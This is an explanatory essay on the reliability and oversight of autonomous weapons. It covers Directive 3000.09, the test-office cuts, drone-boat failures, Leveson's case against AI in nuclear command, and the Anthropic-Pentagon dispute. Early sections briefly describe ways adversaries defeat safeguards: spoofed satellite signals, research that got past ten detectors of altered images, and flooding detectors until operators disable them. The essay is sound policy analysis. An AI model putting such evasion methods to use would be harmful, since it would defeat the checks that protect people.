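In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that a detector cannot always learn to do its job as well as possible, for example when the two kinds of input overlap. They also found conditions under which it can. Accidents seldom produce exactly the inputs that a detector handles worst. But at Thule the moon's echo may have looked like an ordinary nearby object by the time the computer received it, so a detector that saw only the processed signal might have found nothing unusual.

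### When an opponent chooses the conditions

An enemy can attack the safeguards. A drone restricted to a certain area has to calculate its position, and false satellite signals can make that calculation wrong. An enemy can also trigger a safeguard deliberately to stop the system from working. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which made the cars stop and wait for help. That was only a nuisance, but an enemy could very easily defeat a missile defence that shut down whenever something odd happened.

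Detectors of unfamiliar inputs fare worst, because an enemy can search for inputs that they accept. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting images altered to deceive a classifier and got past all ten. An enemy could also flood a detector with harmless but unfamiliar inputs until its operators turned it off.

Physical limits are harder to defeat because no false signal can make a drone with one warhead fire two, or fly further than its fuel allows. These limits reduce the harm a failure can do, but they don't make failure less likely. An enemy could still try to direct the single warhead at the wrong target.

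### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains the main American rules on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only individual targets, or specific groups of them, that an operator has selected.

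The directive bans neither kind. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version did not require a "human in the loop" either. The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

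The directive combines several of the safeguards described above. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get an operator's input. Its developers must test it under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and look for unanticipated behaviour. They must also show that they can reprogram it quickly, and must retest it when they change the software. After the weapon enters service, officials must watch for changes in its surroundings, its data and the way people use it.

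The directive sets no numerical reliability requirement for the weapon. It calls for tests that give "sufficient confidence" and reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", although it also orders work on minimum thresholds. Its definition of failure includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", so the Pentagon officially recognises the problem that Smith and Borning described. The definition also states that reducing failures does not mean never firing the weapon.

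Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them before fielding. A substantial change in algorithms, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review. A similar rule might have prevented the loss of the first Ariane 5, which reused software from Ariane 4 on a different trajectory.

However, weapons that defend a ship or base against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment do not need the senior review if an operator supervises them. This exemption appears to cover most uses of Patriot and Aegis, and crews have shot down friendly aircraft with both. These systems would still need testing. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to limit such waivers and noted that the directive does not apply to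 the CIA, which has used armed drones.

Limits on use that seem clear when written can become unclear in practice. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. In DARPA's example, the radar lost its targets because a group split up in a similar way.

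CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should also treat the software that chooses targets as a weapon system. The directive covers automatic targeting functions within a weapon but excludes systems that are not weapons. Separate planning software may therefore not have to meet the directive's requirements, even if it does more than the missile to determine whom a strike kills.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 version, which seems to be the latest public text. Under the memorandum's definitions, restrictions on use can make a weapon reliable without making it robust. It defines reliability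 as performance "under given conditions", and robustness as the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including ones outside those intended.

The Pentagon is also preparing for more autonomy. Its targeting doctrine of April 2026, which Bloomberg reviewed, suggests that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Congress could require that by law. A provision by Senator Mark Kelly would keep lethal force under human authority, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. But Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version of the defence bill in July to protest the war with Iran, and it had not advanced by October,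 according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

### Who checks the limits

Much of this depends on the Pentagon's operational test office, which Congress created in 1983 to oversee weapons tests independently. Under Directive 3000.09, the office must set standards for testing autonomous weapons, judge whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and approve the test plans for major programmes. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, but they usually want their weapons to pass, and fewer outsiders now check those tests.

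In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. That may be a good sign, since teams should look for risks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in service, which is more worrying because monitoring is how the Pentagon would find out that conditions had changed. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is too few to represent 300. The Pentagon had filled only three of ten posts in the division that helps teams apply its AI guidelines.

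The Pentagon may also find it harder to learn from mistakes. According to Military Times, an internal review in May 2026 found that the Pentagon's work on preventing civilian harm had lost staff and funding for a data system, and that a senior committee had stopped meeting. At a congressional hearing in September, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa said that statistical systems can react very differently to slightly different inputs, and that investigators may struggle to work out why a system made a recommendation.

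Recent trials of drone boats have exposed several problems. Reuters reported that during a Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled and another ran into its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. Reuters attributed the problems to software failures and human error, including faulty communication between the boats' own systems and software from another company.

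In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that more than a dozen boats using software from Anduril, a weapons company, had failed in a Navy exercise that May. The boats rejected their commands and went into a safe mode that left them drifting, at risk of being hit by other vessels. A test of the company's anti-drone system in August had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons.

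That is a fair reply, because the faults appeared in tests, which are meant to find them. Most look like ordinary errors that engineers can correct, so they are poor evidence of a permanent limit. They are still a good reason not to cut back on tests. The drifting boats also show that a safe mode can be dangerous in a crowded sea.

### Keeping AI out of nuclear command

Leveson proposes a much stricter limit for nuclear command, the network through which leaders receive warnings and give orders. She would allow only the most rigorous engineering there. In her view, this rules out AI because nobody can provide enough assurance that it will behave safely. She would also minimise ordinary software wherever hardware is easier to trust.

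Her model is the way engineers have kept nuclear bombs from exploding by accident, through isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Isolation means barriers keep electrical energy away from the detonators. Incompatibility means the barriers open only for a signal that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. Inoperability means that in a fire or crash, a part essential to detonation fails before the barriers do.

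These safeguards work without anyone predicting the accident, because a fire destroys the vital part regardless of what started it. Leveson may give them too much credit for the outcome of the 1968 bomber crash at Thule, since the conventional explosives in the bombs detonated and American weapons only began to receive the full set of safeguards in the 1970s.

Leveson cites the space shuttle's flight software as proof that programs can be more reliable than most are, and credits careful work on its requirements. She accepts that making systems simple enough to be safe might mean giving up more functions than leaders would tolerate. She prefers to remove as much complexity as is feasible and use stronger methods of analysis for the rest.

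Leveson's argument is strongest for detonation and launch, where doing nothing is safe in almost every circumstance. It is less decisive for warning systems, which can also fail by not giving a warning. An AI system that only helped analysts compare satellite and radar data might reveal a false alarm sooner, if they had time to check its work. Her judgement of AI dates from 2019, and AI has improved enormously since. But researchers still cannot list the conditions in which a large model will fail, which was her reason for excluding AI.

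Governments have accepted part of her case. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A White House framework issued the month before, alongside Biden's memorandum on AI, contained a similar rule. In a memorandum of June 2026, the White House rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which seems to include the framework. Congress had separately written the principle of positive human action into the defence act for 2025. The White House also promised a classified annex in the new memorandum, which may deal with the matter.

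### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier may also try to restrict how its customer uses a system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million from July 2025. It refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use, and in February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree.

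Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that these weapons needed safeguards that did not yet exist and that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work together on reliability.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and would not let any company dictate its operational decisions. The Pentagon did not claim that Claude was reliable enough. On 27 February Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over the military and said he would label the company a supply chain risk. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's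 products.

The *Washington Post* reported that the two sides had also argued about a nuclear attack. A defence official said that when the Pentagon asked whether it could use Claude to help stop an incoming missile, Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to uses in missile defence. If the official was right, the arrangement would have been unworkable, because there would be no time to call a supplier with a missile on its way.

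Anthropic sued in March, and on 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law. The White House memorandum in June adopted the Pentagon's main argument. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. It also tells agencies to end contracts, where the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

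The dispute involved claims about reliability, authority and law, and settling one does not settle the others. Amodei's claim about reliability fits the public evidence. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, AI agents often gave inconsistent results and were poor at recognising their own failures on open-ended tasks. But Amodei published no failure rate for a weapon, and his claim was about the models of early 2026, not every autonomous weapon. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy drone could find and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, and a narrow system like that is much easier to test than a general-purpose model.

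Elected governments normally decide how their armed forces fight, and a weapon that its supplier could switch off remotely would have one more way to fail. But suppliers of engines and explosives routinely state the conditions in which their products are safe. A product used outside those limits will fail even if the buyer has full authority to ignore them. A company can also decline to sell a product for a given purpose without being able to disable what it has sold.

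Permission to use a model for "all lawful purposes" can include tasks the model does badly. Reliability can still affect what is lawful, because the law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a weapon that often fails to do so may be unlawful to use. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute, said that its contract barred using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or policy required human control, and cited Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon could weaken or strengthen that protection when it updates the directive.

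### The cost of waiting

Restrictions can also lead to deaths. When two missiles hit the frigate Stark in 1987, a gun that could have fired at them automatically was on standby. People make terrible mistakes without autonomous weapons, as the crew of the Vincennes did a year later. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, delaying its use will lead to deaths that it would have prevented.

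The strength of this argument depends on the numbers. Suppose drones attack a base once a month and kill two people each time, and a new defence would stop 80 per cent of the attacks. Each month of delay would then lead to 1.6 more deaths on average. Suppose also that six more months of tests would cut the yearly chance of shooting down a friendly helicopter with four people on board from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The delay would lead to 9.6 more deaths, and the tests would prevent about 0.36 a year, so the commander should use the defence at once. If the drones attacked only once in ten years, the delay would lead to 0.08 more deaths, and the tests would be worth doing.

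Hegseth applied this reasoning to defences against drones in a memo of 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials may approve a system for a limited time while they complete the paperwork. The Pentagon said in its announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, that the memo does not authorise anyone to compromise safety.

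This seems sensible for weapons that soldiers need now. But the memo puts more pressure on officials who refuse a request, since each refusal requires a signed explanation. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. That avoids pointless work, but somebody has to notice the change. Ariane 5's builders regarded their guidance units as already tested, even though the new rocket was a material change.

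There may be little time to get this right. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its commanders will need measured failure rates to compare the risk of using a weapon with the risk of waiting, but the test office that would check those rates has half the staff it had in early 2025.
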